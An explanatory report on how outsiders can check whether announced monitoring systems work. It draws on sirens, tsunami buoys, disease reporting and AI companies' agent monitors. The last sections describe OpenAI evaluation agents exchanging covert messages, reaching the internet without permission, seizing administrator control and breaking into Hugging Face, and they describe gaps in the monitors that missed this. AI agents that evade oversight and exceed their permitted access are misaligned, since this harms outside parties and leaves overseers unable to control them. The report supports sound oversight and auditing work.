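# Verifying that announced monitoring and incident-detection systems actually work

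## What it means for a monitoring system to work

A monitoring system watches for a particular kind of harmful event and alerts someone who can do something about it. Tide gauges and seismometers feed tsunami warnings, hospitals and laboratories report unusual illness to health authorities, and a worldwide network of sensors detects tremors from nuclear explosions. More recently, AI companies have announced systems that watch their own models for dangerous behaviour. The operator of each system, such as a ministry, a county office or a company, also tells the public what the system can do. Most of the time nothing happens, and a broken system then looks much the same from outside as a working one.

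A monitoring system's announced capacity is what the operator or its government says the system can do. Its operating capacity is what it would detect and report if an incident happened now. The two can become very different without anyone noticing. The difference matters mostly to outside parties, meaning anyone who checks the system without running it, such as auditors, regulators, researchers, journalists, and affected members of the public.

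### From a signal to a warning

A monitoring system turns an event into a useful warning in six steps, and a failure at any step can waste good work at all the others. For a tornado, a weather radar detects rotation inside a storm (sensing) and sends the data to a forecast office (transmission), where software and staff look for the patterns that tornadoes make (analysis). A forecaster judges whether the pattern is real (human review) and takes it to whoever has the authority to issue a public warning, often the same person (escalation). Finally, the warning has to reach people by siren, phone or radio while they still have time to get to a basement (warning).

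On 18 August 2026, some tornado sirens in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, failed to sound during a tornado warning. Nick Crneckiy, a West Allis resident, received the warning on his phone but heard no siren at Greenfield Park, where he normally would have, so he contacted a local television station. TMJ4's *West Allis resident raises concerns after tornado sirens fail during severe weather* (2026) reported that the county had confirmed an equipment failure. That Friday, a spokesperson for the county's Office of Emergency Management told TMJ4 that the sirens themselves were not broken, but the radio signal that sets them off had not reached the older ones. The office estimated that the fault affected about 20 of the county's 58 sirens and took about 15 minutes to find and fix. Tornado warnings often give people less time than that. An inspector who had looked at each siren the day before might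 well have passed them all.

Sirens may also stay silent because the conditions for sounding them have not been met. Six weeks earlier, on 3 July, a fatal storm hit the Lake Geneva area in nearby Walworth County, and the sirens there stayed quiet through the first warning. FOX6's *Walworth County storm* reports that the county's 66 siren sites sound automatically only for a tornado warning or for a thunderstorm warning with winds of at least 80 miles per hour. The first warning, at 11:53 a.m., was for gusts of 70. The sirens sounded in the affected towns at 12:28 p.m., when forecasters issued a tornado warning. To distinguish this silence from Milwaukee's, an outside party needs to know the trigger rule as well as whether the sirens sounded. Whether 80 miles per hour is the right threshold is a separate question.

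AI companies have built a similar chain around their AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of about 30,000 agents running at any one time inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, far more than its staff could watch. In agent monitoring, software therefore records the instructions each agent received, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. A second AI model, the monitor, reads these records, usually after the agent has acted, and flags the suspicious ones. Another automated stage discards common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a few researchers read the most worrying cases. They escalate what they cannot explain to staff who can reverse the damage or tighten the agent's restrictions. Anthropic described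 a pipeline of this kind in its April 2026 risk update, with people reviewing about 50 records a week. Some companies also run classifiers that block risky actions before they happen.

A monitor can flag an incident without any person seeing it. Anthropic reported two incidents in which one of its models inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the later stages passed neither on to a human reviewer, probably because the filter focused on more serious dangers. Someone also needs to be responsible for the flags that get through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that decides each consequential action, because otherwise an escalation cannot end in a decision that anyone is accountable for.

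### Announced, installed, running, effective

An operator who says that a system is "in place" may mean any of four things. The system may be announced, meaning someone has publicly promised or described it. It may be installed, meaning the equipment or software is there. It may be running, meaning it is on and delivering usable data now. Or it may be effective, meaning that if an incident began now, a warning would reach someone in time. People easily take evidence for one of these as evidence for the next.

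Milwaukee County had announced a complete new siren network for early 2027. After the storm, the county first said that about half of its sirens were already on the new system. That Friday, a spokesperson said that 20 of 58, about a third, had been fully replaced and commissioned, and that the others were at different stages of replacement. The first figure may have included sirens that crews had installed but not finished commissioning, although the county had described that half as already operating. The county called the older sirens "still active", but it knew that they were weak. In CBS 58's *Milwaukee County official explains why some tornado sirens failed during severe storms*, County Supervisor Justin Bielinski described them as more prone to failures.

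An installed system can also be off without its operator knowing. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters did not work on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no records that might have revealed the problem, and the absence of alarms did not show that the filters were working. After discovering the gap, Anthropic ran another model over every message the contractors and its own teams had sent there. That model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from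 deliberate attempts to test the models. Luckily, staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

Checking that a monitoring system is effective is harder than checking that it is running, because effectiveness concerns events that have not happened yet. Auditors make a related distinction between design effectiveness (whether a control would work if people carried it out as described) and operating effectiveness (whether people did carry it out over a period).

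### The basic measures

An outside party can test whether a monitoring system works by measuring five quantities. Coverage is the share of the relevant places, people or activity that the system observes. Availability is the share of time it is running and delivering usable data. A system with 95% availability is out of service for about 18 days a year.

Detection probability is the chance that the system flags a covered incident while it is running. It depends heavily on the incident. One of Anthropic's monitors caught 87% of a set of 20 hard test cases. It caught 63% when testers put a long stretch of harmless activity before the same cases, and 32% when they put harmless activity both before and after, although Anthropic considers that last arrangement less like its real setup. A single published detection figure therefore depends on which incidents the operator chose to count.

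The false-alarm rate is how often the system flags something when no incident has happened. Making a system more sensitive helps it detect incidents but tends to raise this rate. If Walworth County had set its sirens to sound at 70 miles per hour, they would have gone off at 11:53, but they would also go off in many storms that do little harm, until residents stopped heeding them. When a system checks many records, even a tiny rate creates a lot of work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, which still comes to roughly 100,000 flags a week. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Filters are supposed to pick the right 50, so serious cases are not necessarily lost, but finding them depends heavily on the filters. At that pace, reviewers would need nearly two years to read 5,000 flags from a single incident. They could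 presumably work faster in an emergency, but how much faster is unknown.

Latency is the time from the start of an incident until someone able to act learns of it. Pistillo and colleagues split the response to an AI incident into three lags and illustrate them with a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The latency was about 18 minutes if the first reviewer had the authority to stop the run, but it could have been close to three hours if the reviewer had to find someone else. In either case, the agent was free to continue until the company stopped it, which is a good reason to ask an operator for all three times and not only the first.

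### The chance of a timely warning

These measures combine by multiplication. For an incident to end in a timely warning, the system has to cover it, be running when it happens, flag it, get the flag through review to someone with authority, and do all this while action can still help. Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "given that":

P(timely warning | incident) = P(covered) × P(running | covered) × P(flagged | covered and running) × P(reviewed and escalated | flagged) × P(in time | reviewed and escalated)

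Each factor on the right is also conditional on an incident having occurred and all the earlier links having held. Suppose the values are 0.90 for coverage, 0.95 for availability, 0.80 for detection, 0.70 for review and 0.80 for arriving in time. Of 1,000 incidents, 900 fall where the system is looking, and it is running for 855 of them. It flags 684. Reviewers recognise and pass on 479, and the warning arrives in time for 383. The product is about 0.38, so more than six in ten incidents end without a timely warning, even though no factor is below 0.70.

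An operator of this system could truthfully advertise an 80% detection rate. The arithmetic can also guide spending. A perfect detector would raise the total only to 0.48, while better staffing that lifted review from 0.70 to 0.90 would raise it to 0.49. Review also deserves attention because a person can see a flag and dismiss it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags on faulty training tasks as false positives.

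The phrase "given that" matters in the formula because published averages mostly describe ordinary days, and incidents tend to come on bad ones. The storm that hit Milwaukee also left thousands of people in the area without power (Thomas, 2026, *Severe storms Tuesday damage property, down trees and leave thousands without power*). The county's spokesperson gave no cause for the radio fault, so the outages may be unrelated. But any system that needs mains electricity will be less available during such a storm than over the year as a whole. If availability in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.70 during the storm, the total drops from 0.38 to 0.28, while the annual average barely changes.

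Coverage figures mislead in the same way, and usually by more. Suppose the system watches 90% of all activity, but half of all incidents begin in the other 10%. The formula uses the share of incidents covered, which is 0.50, so the chance of a timely warning falls to 0.21. If nine in ten incidents begin in the unwatched part, it falls to 0.04. In both cases the operator can still report 90% coverage. These cases are realistic because sensors tend to go where they are cheap to install, unusual activities get monitored last, and an adversary who knows of a gap will use it.

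Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026. In its April update, the company stated that its main monitoring of agents left out most evaluations, the tests a developer uses to measure what a model can do. In cybersecurity evaluations, models are asked to break into computers, often with their usual safeguards reduced. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during evaluations in an outside firm's test environment. A month later, it wrote that what its monitoring work had missed "was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI had a similar experience that summer with a declared monitoring gap of under 0.1% of traffic.

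### Who can check, and why they need to

Outside parties differ mainly in how much of the chain they can see. Residents see only the last link, but that was enough for Crneckiy. Journalists can question an operator and publish the answers, or report that it gave none. TMJ4 at first got no response, even after visiting the county's office. Legislators' questions carry more weight, but a letter can't compel an operator to answer. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluations behind the company's July incidents and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The company's reply did not address the question, so the office had to ask again.

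Researchers without inside access have to rely on what operators publish. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used safety policies, risk reports and legislation to assemble a composite picture of a leading AI company's controls, and found about 50 gaps. The public record had fairly detailed information on the monitors but little on who governs them. It did not identify who held four responsibilities, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the duty to report incidents to the regulator. Companies may well have assigned these responsibilities internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

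Regulators can demand reports, and in fields such as nuclear power and banking they send inspectors to the site. An auditor, who checks an operator's claims against evidence, sees as much as the law or the contract allows. At AI companies, outsiders have had the deepest access through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Even then, access can be severely limited. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who investigated an incident at OpenAI could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly.

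Operators can overstate their capacity in good faith, so checking their claims does not presume that they lie. The simplest way this happens is that they describe only the parts they have thought about. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the contractor gap was still open, and The Next Web reports that the company later explained it had not considered those platforms a source of risk. It has since revised its rating of the risk its models posed that February from "very low" to "low". Operators also test the links that are easiest to test. In April Anthropic published pages of detection rates for its monitors, but it had run only one simple test of the filtering stage behind one of them, and it had not evaluated how well its staff's follow-up investigations catch a misbehaving model. Anthropic disclosed these limits clearly, but a reader who remembers only the detection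 rates will still overestimate the whole system.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and concludes that the field still lacks settled methods and common terms. It defines monitoring to include any type of measurement, continuous or not. Under that definition, a company that samples a few records each month and one that checks every action as it happens can both truthfully announce that they monitor their AI.

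## Warning systems found missing or unfinished when disaster came

When a disaster strikes, people outside the organization that runs a warning system can finally see how it performs. Journalists, researchers and official reviewers reconstruct who knew what and when, and anyone can compare their account with what the operator had announced. It is also useful to examine what an outsider could have found out before the disaster, and from which record.

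### Indonesia's tsunami buoys

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed about 228,000 people in 14 countries, and Indonesia then built a national warning system. According to the University of Toledo's *What happened to Indonesia’s early warning system for tsunami detection?* (2018), the system was complete in 2008 and combined seismometers, tide gauges, satellite positioning and buoys. Seismometers can detect a large undersea earthquake within minutes, but they can't measure how much water it has moved. A pressure sensor on the seabed detects the wave as it passes overhead, and a buoy relays the reading to shore.

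On 28 September 2018 a magnitude-7.5 earthquake struck Central Sulawesi, and a tsunami hit the city of Palu. None of Indonesia's 22 tsunami-detection buoys was working. Sutopo Purwo Nugroho, spokesman for the national disaster agency, said they had been out of service since 2012 for lack of funding, according to The New Daily's *Indonesia tsunami early-detection buoys haven’t worked for six years* (2018). The ASEAN Post's *Indonesia needs a better tsunami warning system* also lists vandalism, theft and neglect as causes, and cites Sutopo's figures that the country had 56 tsunami sirens and needed about 1,000. The disaster left 4,340 people dead or missing, according to the official count cited in Reksa's paper on the warning system.

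The disaster agency had publicly reported lost or damaged buoys in July 2011, March 2016 and December 2017, according to The Conversation. The 2016 earthquake off Sumatra, which caused panic in the coastal city of Padang, also revealed that none of the buoys worked. An outsider who read the agency's statements, and not only descriptions of the system, could have known this two years before the disaster. But there seems to have been no agreed public list of when each buoy last sent a signal, and counts of the broken buoys varied. In Tempo's *25 Tsunami Early Warning Buoys Inoperable*, the same spokesman counted 25.

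The timing of the Palu tsunami suggests that working buoys would not have saved thousands of lives. *Lessons Learned from Palu Tsunami*, by Kodijat, Arif and colleagues, puts the earthquake at 18:02 local time. A security camera at nearby Wani recorded the tsunami three and a half minutes later. The meteorological agency issued its first bulletin at 18:07, with a warning for the district of Donggala and only a lower-level advisory for Palu. The waves reached Palu's coast between about 18:10 and 18:13. So people in Wani had no chance of an official warning, and people in Palu had three to six minutes if the bulletin reached them immediately. A buoy can only report a wave that has already reached it, so it probably could not have given them much more time.

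The warning failed at the last step, between the agency and the people on the beach. *Lessons Learned from Palu Tsunami*, a second presentation of the same name by Arif, Kodijat and colleagues, states that the warning followed the agreed procedure and that neither staff nor instruments made an error. This can be true without being very reassuring, because staff can follow a procedure perfectly when it does not call for the instruments that are missing. According to the University of Toledo's account, no tide instrument was close enough to Palu to measure the local wave.

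The UN's disaster-reduction office, UNDRR, commissioned a study of this "last mile" and summarises it in *Limitations and challenges of early warning systems*. The researchers interviewed 70 eyewitnesses and survivors. The International Tsunami Information Center lists a failure of the warning chain and a false sense of security among their main findings. The second finding matters for any announced system. Where a tsunami can arrive within minutes, people have to run uphill when the ground shakes, but someone who expects an official warning may wait for it.

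After Palu, the state technology agency announced a plan for buoys at 13 locations, seabed cables at seven and acoustic sensors at three, all to be fully operational in 2024, according to VOI's *BPPT Develops Tsunami Early Detection Technology*. The new buoys also failed. Antara reported that the research agency that had taken over the work said they were two years old and expensive to operate, and that the president ordered repairs. The head of the research agency later responded to claims that it had abandoned the buoys for lack of budget, telling Antara that its task, and its predecessor's, had only ever been research. In November 2024, Djawanews quoted the head of the meteorological agency as saying that Indonesia had no undersea tsunami sensors.

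The technology agency had presented the second set of buoys as a working national network with a completion date. In the dispute over them, its successor described them as an experiment, which needs no permanent budget. An outsider could have asked in 2019 which agency would pay to keep the buoys running in 2024.

### The equipment at South Lhonak Lake

South Lhonak is a glacial lake high in the Himalayas, in the Indian state of Sikkim. A ridge of loose debris left by the glacier holds back the water, and if the ridge gives way, the lake empties into the valley below. The Reuters journalists Dickie, Patel and Withers reported that scientists had warned of this for years while officials worked on a design and looked for funding.

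The warning system was due in 2022, but Kaushik and Patel report in *Early warning system for India’s flooded glacial lake was delayed* that work began only in September 2023. Krishna Vatsa, a member of India's National Disaster Management Authority, told them that the lake lies in a sensitive border area and is accessible only from July to September, and that every agency had to obtain clearances and agree on one date. The organisers could not manage this in 2022, so they lost a year.

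On 8 September 2023 the state's disaster authority held a workshop at which Swiss scientists handed over two monitoring stations. About 30 Indian and Swiss experts then went on a ten-day expedition to South Lhonak and a neighbouring lake, but did not fully install the system (Mongabay-India, 2023). The Wire later recounted that on 23 September a Bengali newspaper reported the decision to set up an early warning system and added that cameras were already at the lake. A reader could easily have concluded that someone was monitoring the lake, but the devices meant to send data had lost power that month for an unknown reason, according to reports summarised by Outlook India.

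South Lhonak Lake burst its banks on the night of 3 October. Radar images in *Satellite image-based studies of South Lhonak Lake* (2023), from the Indian space agency ISRO, show that about 105 hectares of the lake had drained by six the next morning. A later scientific study, which ReliefWeb summarises, reported 55 dead and 70 missing.

A finished system could have given 90 minutes' warning, according to an estimate in Eastern Eye. That would be plenty of time to leave a riverbank, but the estimate assumes that people would have passed the warning on, and communication failed that night. A senior civil servant in Sikkim, quoted in The Wire, wrote that the order to open the gates of the Dikchu dam came at 2 a.m. on 4 October, when the flood had already arrived there. The staff at Dikchu did not know that the dam at Chungthang, further up the river, had already broken, and there was "no notified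 chain of commands". Farooq Azam, a glaciologist interviewed by Dickie and colleagues, also doubted how much a working system would have helped.

Crews can reach the lake only in summer, so an outsider could have worked out that a system missing at the end of September 2022 would still be missing the following June. Outsiders could not have known that the stations had lost power, because no public page showed when the stations had last sent data. India has since announced plans to monitor more of its 56 at-risk glacial lakes, and outsiders can now ask of each one whether the system has been installed and whether it is still sending data.

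### China's disease-reporting network

After the SARS epidemic that began in 2002, China built a computer network through which hospitals report infectious diseases directly to national authorities in Beijing. It was meant to stop local officials from withholding bad news. Officials described the network as fast, thorough and immune from meddling.

In late December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan identified cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. China already had a reporting definition for such cases and a network that was supposed to bypass intermediate offices, but the news went up through those offices. Li (2020), in *An Outbreak of NCIP (2019-nCoV) Infection in China*, writes that health authorities first received a report of the cluster on 29 December. The next day, provincial officials notified the national centre for disease control.

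Outsiders learned of the outbreak almost as early, from a leak. On 30 December the Wuhan health commission sent urgent notices to the city's hospitals, and someone put them online. The US Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* also records that medical workers were trading messages about the cases in chat groups that day. In a post dated 30 December, ProMED (2019), an open service for early news of outbreaks, carried a machine translation of a Chinese report on the notices. WHO (2020) says its China office was informed of the cases on 31 December, and it was still asking the national authorities for more information on 1 January.

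The reporting network was supposed to alert Beijing at once, but Wuhan was already writing to all its hospitals by the time the national centre heard. The two days from a local report to the World Health Organization were slow by that standard, though not for an unknown disease. Local officials had reasons to play the outbreak down, since they would have to answer for it. Overload probably added to the problem as the outbreak grew, because Wuhan's hospitals were receiving hundreds of outpatients a day and doctors had little time to fill in an online form. More staff might fix the overload, but a better computer system will not make a reluctant official report an outbreak.

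The announced capacity also led people to misread official silence. In January 2020, Chinese officials and state media had said little about possible infections in other cities. Ma Jin, director of the School of Public Health at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Sixth Tone that this was encouraging, because hospitals report suspected cases immediately, so the public would know about them.

Ma's reasoning was sound if the network worked. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the disease had or had not reached another city. If the network had a 95% chance of reporting such a spread, hearing nothing would lower the probability of spread from 50% to about 5%. If the network had only a 30% chance, hearing nothing would lower it to about 41%. How much the lack of a report reveals therefore depends on the detection probability, and outsiders had only the designers' claim about that probability,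 not a measurement.

### Saint Helena's siren

On Saint Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic, a warning system's failure came to light without a disaster. In 2021 the island used external funds to buy a siren, known as the Klaxon, for the residents of Jamestown and Rupert's. The St Helena Government has since suspended it as unreliable, after staff searched for faults, attempted repairs and looked into upgrades. In a public notice, the government attributed the failure to persistent problems between the siren's communication technology and the island's terrain. Emergency workers will go back to knocking on doors and using loudhailers, with urgent broadcasts on local radio and digital media.

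As in Milwaukee, the problem was getting a signal to the siren. A trial on site, among the hills, might have exposed this before the purchase. The government did not say when it first knew that the siren was unreliable, so residents cannot tell how long they had been relying on it. Still, withdrawing it publicly helped them, because people who know that no siren will sound have a reason to listen to the radio. In Palu, some people apparently trusted a warning chain that could not reach them in time.

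### The Pacific warnings of July 2025

A magnitude-8.8 earthquake, one of the ten largest since 1900, struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 23:24 UTC on 29 July 2025. This time the announced warning system largely worked as its operators had promised.

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sent its first message after 9 minutes and 39 seconds, according to the timeline its director, McCreery, presented in *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*. That message put the magnitude at 8.0, far too low, and named only Russia and Japan as threatened. The centre corrected the magnitude to 8.7 after 52 minutes and issued a forecast for the whole Pacific after an hour and 43 minutes. Buoys helped to refine the forecast. NOAA, the US agency that runs them, reports that the wave reached the nearest one 26 minutes after the earthquake and lifted it by almost three feet. Data from three buoys were available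 within about an hour. The wave took about six hours to reach Hawaii, so people there had most of that time left to prepare. A satellite that happened to measure the tsunami confirmed that the forecast was accurate.

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the messages travelled. The commission, a UNESCO body that coordinates the Pacific system, sent a questionnaire to all 46 member states, and 30 replied. Of the 28 that had received messages from the centre, 24 received all 24 messages, with an average delay of about four minutes. However, the first message took 27 minutes to reach Indonesia, which had by then issued its own bulletin. One message reached Costa Rica 74 minutes late, and Samoa never received the last one. The Solomon Islands considered the centre's forecast of waves of one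 to three metres a false alarm. These results are self-reported, and the 16 states that did not reply may have fared worse.

Operators had tested much of this beforehand. Since 2006 the member states have held a Pacific-wide exercise roughly every two years. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Exercise Pacific Wave 24* describes the last one before the earthquake, which included a live test on 5 November 2024. The warning centres sent a dummy message, and 11 countries and territories reported back. Most of them received it within about two minutes, usually by email. The report is inconsistent about whether Argentina received it. Fax was unreliable. One of Hong Kong's fax lines failed to receive a message, and French Polynesia had received no faxed bulletins from the Hawaii centre since 2021. When the earthquake came, no responding country depended on fax for its first notice.

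The exercise tested the last step, warning the public, much less thoroughly. Of the 20 countries that reported on their national exercises, only about two passed the message on. A real event had come closer to testing that step. IBTimes UK's *Tsunami, Earthquake Warning In Hawaii Called Off* reported that a magnitude-7.4 earthquake in the same area on 19 July 2025, ten days before the main one, led the centre to issue a tsunami watch for Hawaii, which it lifted in under 40 minutes.

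In Hawaii, the weak point was getting the warning to the public. Civil Beat (2025) reported that a routine test three days after the 29 July tsunami warning found 26 of the 182 sirens on Oʻahu, the most populous island, in need of repair and another nine beyond repair, nearly one in five in total. Randolph Hack, a resident of Pālolo, barely heard the sirens on the day of the warning. He and others on the neighbourhood board had been asking for repairs to the local siren for two years. Websites with the state's and city's evacuation maps also crashed as people rushed to look at them, according to Government Technology.

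The warning got through, but many people who did not need to leave drove off anyway. *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic* (Angarone, 2026) summarises the city's own review, which found that 92% of the vehicle traffic during the jam was unnecessary. According to the review, the Pacific centre alerted the city within minutes, and the roads in the main evacuation zone had largely cleared by the time the first wave was due. The evacuation caused no deaths.

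In October 2023, two months after the Maui wildfires, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2023) put a map online that shows the public the condition of every siren as of the latest monthly test. Residents of Pālolo could learn from it, before any disaster, that their siren was broken. Publishing the fault did not get the siren repaired, but it let residents know not to count on it.

Luck also contributed to the good outcome. Vasily Titov, a tsunami modeller at NOAA, said most of the energy passed south of Hawaii and some of the biggest waves struck coasts where hardly anyone lives. He believes this was the first ocean-wide tsunami of such a scale to cause no direct deaths, and he considers the forecast one of several reasons. The buoys could also have been out of service. During an earlier outage, all four US buoys closest to the Kuril Trench, where this earthquake happened, had stopped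 responding. PEER, a US group that speaks for public employees, publicized the outage, and its director compared the system to "a fire alarm that cannot ring". If the same earthquake had struck during that outage, forecasters would have waited longer for a direct measurement of the wave.

### Causes that recur

The Indonesian buoys failed twice because they were not maintained, and upkeep is also under strain in places where the warnings worked. Hawaii's legislature set aside $10 million over two years for its sirens, but age, vandalism and theft keep disabling more of them while crews make repairs. The US programme that pays for most of the states' work on tsunami risk received $4 million in 2025, down from its usual $6 million, KTVZ reported. Donors or special budgets tend to pay for equipment, as in Sikkim and on Saint Helena, while repairs have to compete for money every year. An outsider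 assessing whether a system will still be running in five years should therefore check whether the operator's budget includes maintenance.

A national agency typically runs the sensors, but a city, a dam operator or a broadcaster has to reach the people in danger. Each can do its own job well and assume that the other will do the rest. The agency's part is also easier to test, because a dummy message to a few dozen professionals doesn't disturb a whole town the way a siren test does. When Germany tested the whole system, from agency to public, on its 2020 warning day, the alerts to the public came late. The report on the last drill that included the public is worth requesting, with the number of people the message reached.

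Reluctance to report is harder to detect from documents. An official who reports an outbreak may see a market close and take the blame, while most of the benefit goes to people in other cities. Direct reporting reduces the number of officials who can interfere, but someone still has to enter the first case. The best available evidence of reluctance is probably how quickly the same offices reported earlier, smaller outbreaks.

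Finally, people mistake a ceremony for proof that a system is finished. In Sikkim, the handover of two stations did take place and the newspaper report about cameras was accurate, but neither meant that a warning could reach anyone. An outsider can easily avoid this mistake by asking when the equipment last sent data and who received it.

### Why case histories give no failure rate

Published cases are heavily tilted towards failure, because a tsunami that kills thousands brings journalists, UN studies and academic papers, while a warning that works, followed by a wave that harms nobody, may get only a paragraph in the local news. A failure rate calculated from published cases can therefore be badly misleading, and four failures and one success do not mean that 80% of warning systems fail.

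Let f be the true share of disasters in which the warning system fails, a the chance that somebody publishes a detailed history of a failure, and b the chance that somebody publishes one of a success. The share of failures among the published histories is then:

fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Suppose that 80% of warning-system failures are written up and published, but only 2% of successes are. If systems fail in 10% of 1,000 disasters, readers will find 80 accounts of failure and 18 of success, so 82% of the published cases are failures. If systems fail in half of the disasters, readers will find 400 accounts of failure and 10 of success, so 98% are failures. Someone who has read half a dozen cases could hardly tell these situations apart, even though the true failure rate is five times as high in the second. Readers can't work out the true rate from the published cases because nobody knows what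 share of failures and successes are published.

Many systems also never face the event they were built for. BioWatch, a US network that samples city air for biological weapons, has never faced a large attack, so there is no record of how it performs in one. A list of disasters would not show that Saint Helena's siren failed, because it failed between them. The months in which nothing came to light did not get the attention that followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

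The same bias affects conclusions about causes. Investigators easily find poor upkeep in the history of a failure because they are looking for what went wrong. But Hawaii had broken sirens, a short-staffed emergency department and overloaded websites in July 2025, and no one died. Measuring how much a fault raises the risk requires knowing how common it is among systems that performed well, and few people write those histories. A case history also cannot establish what would have happened otherwise. The buoys off Indonesia were certainly not working, but whether working ones would have saved anyone in Palu is a matter of judgement.

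A single case can disprove a claim. Wuhan showed that reports in a direct-reporting network can still be delayed at the local level, however many other outbreaks the network may have caught. Outsiders can also use case histories to decide which links to examine first. Some of these links, such as the chain of command at the Dikchu dam, would be hard to guess from a diagram of the system.

Reviewers can reduce the bias by deciding in advance which events to study. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission recommends a review whenever forecasters expect a tsunami of more than one metre in any country of the region, whether or not the warnings worked. A detailed account of the Kamchatka warnings exists because of that rule. But since the rule depends on the forecast, a moderate tsunami that forecasters badly underestimated could escape review. A rule based on tide-gauge measurements would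 catch most of these cases.

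## An AI developer's declared monitoring and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Four months earlier, OpenAI had published a precise figure for how much of its agents' work it monitored. In August it published a timeline of what its staff had noticed before and after the break-in, so outsiders can compare the monitoring it declared with what happened.

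### The 99.9% figure

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from agents that write and run code for its staff. The monitor, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read each agent's full record and checked for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended. The company sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups that the monitor did not reach.

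OpenAI also reported that some agents had, for example, tried to upload files to the public internet, but that it had not detected any sabotage or scheming (a model secretly working against its developers). It said the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour that no employee had reported.

Comparing a monitor with employees' reports is a real test, because the employees noticed those cases without its help, but it is a lenient one. People report what they happen to see, and an agent that hides its conduct well may escape both the employees and the monitor. The strength of the test also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, that result could not firmly rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%, because a monitor that misses one such case in ten would still have about a 4% chance of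 catching all 30.

The 99.9% figure applies only to internal coding traffic. OpenAI also runs huge numbers of agents in research workloads, where it trains new models and tests what they can do, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were among them. A company with ten million coding sessions and ten million research sessions could truthfully announce that it monitors 99.9% of its coding sessions while monitoring none of its research sessions, and so only about half of its agents' activity.

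### What OpenAI noticed before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it intended to keep separate from the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The timeline in the technical report OpenAI published in August dates the first signs of trouble to well before July.

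In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and on 26 May some of the agents reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store to exchange messages and other agents going online when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted the company to an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

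The agents continued for another week, until their traffic knocked the package store offline late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. OpenAI let its cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. Its responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or see why it mattered.

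Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. At 04:38 on 11 July, they obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers for the first time, and by 16:07 they were running commands there. The intrusion continued until 13 July. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert from its own systems between 5 July and 19 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data.

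At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity, which staff later linked to ExploitGym. The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which the agents had by then begun, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

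The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after Hugging Face's server first disclosed data, and OpenAI needed another day to connect it to the break-in. Even that delay overstates how well the monitoring worked, because the alert did not detect the break-in itself. If the agents had not later attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have had to wait for a call from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence.

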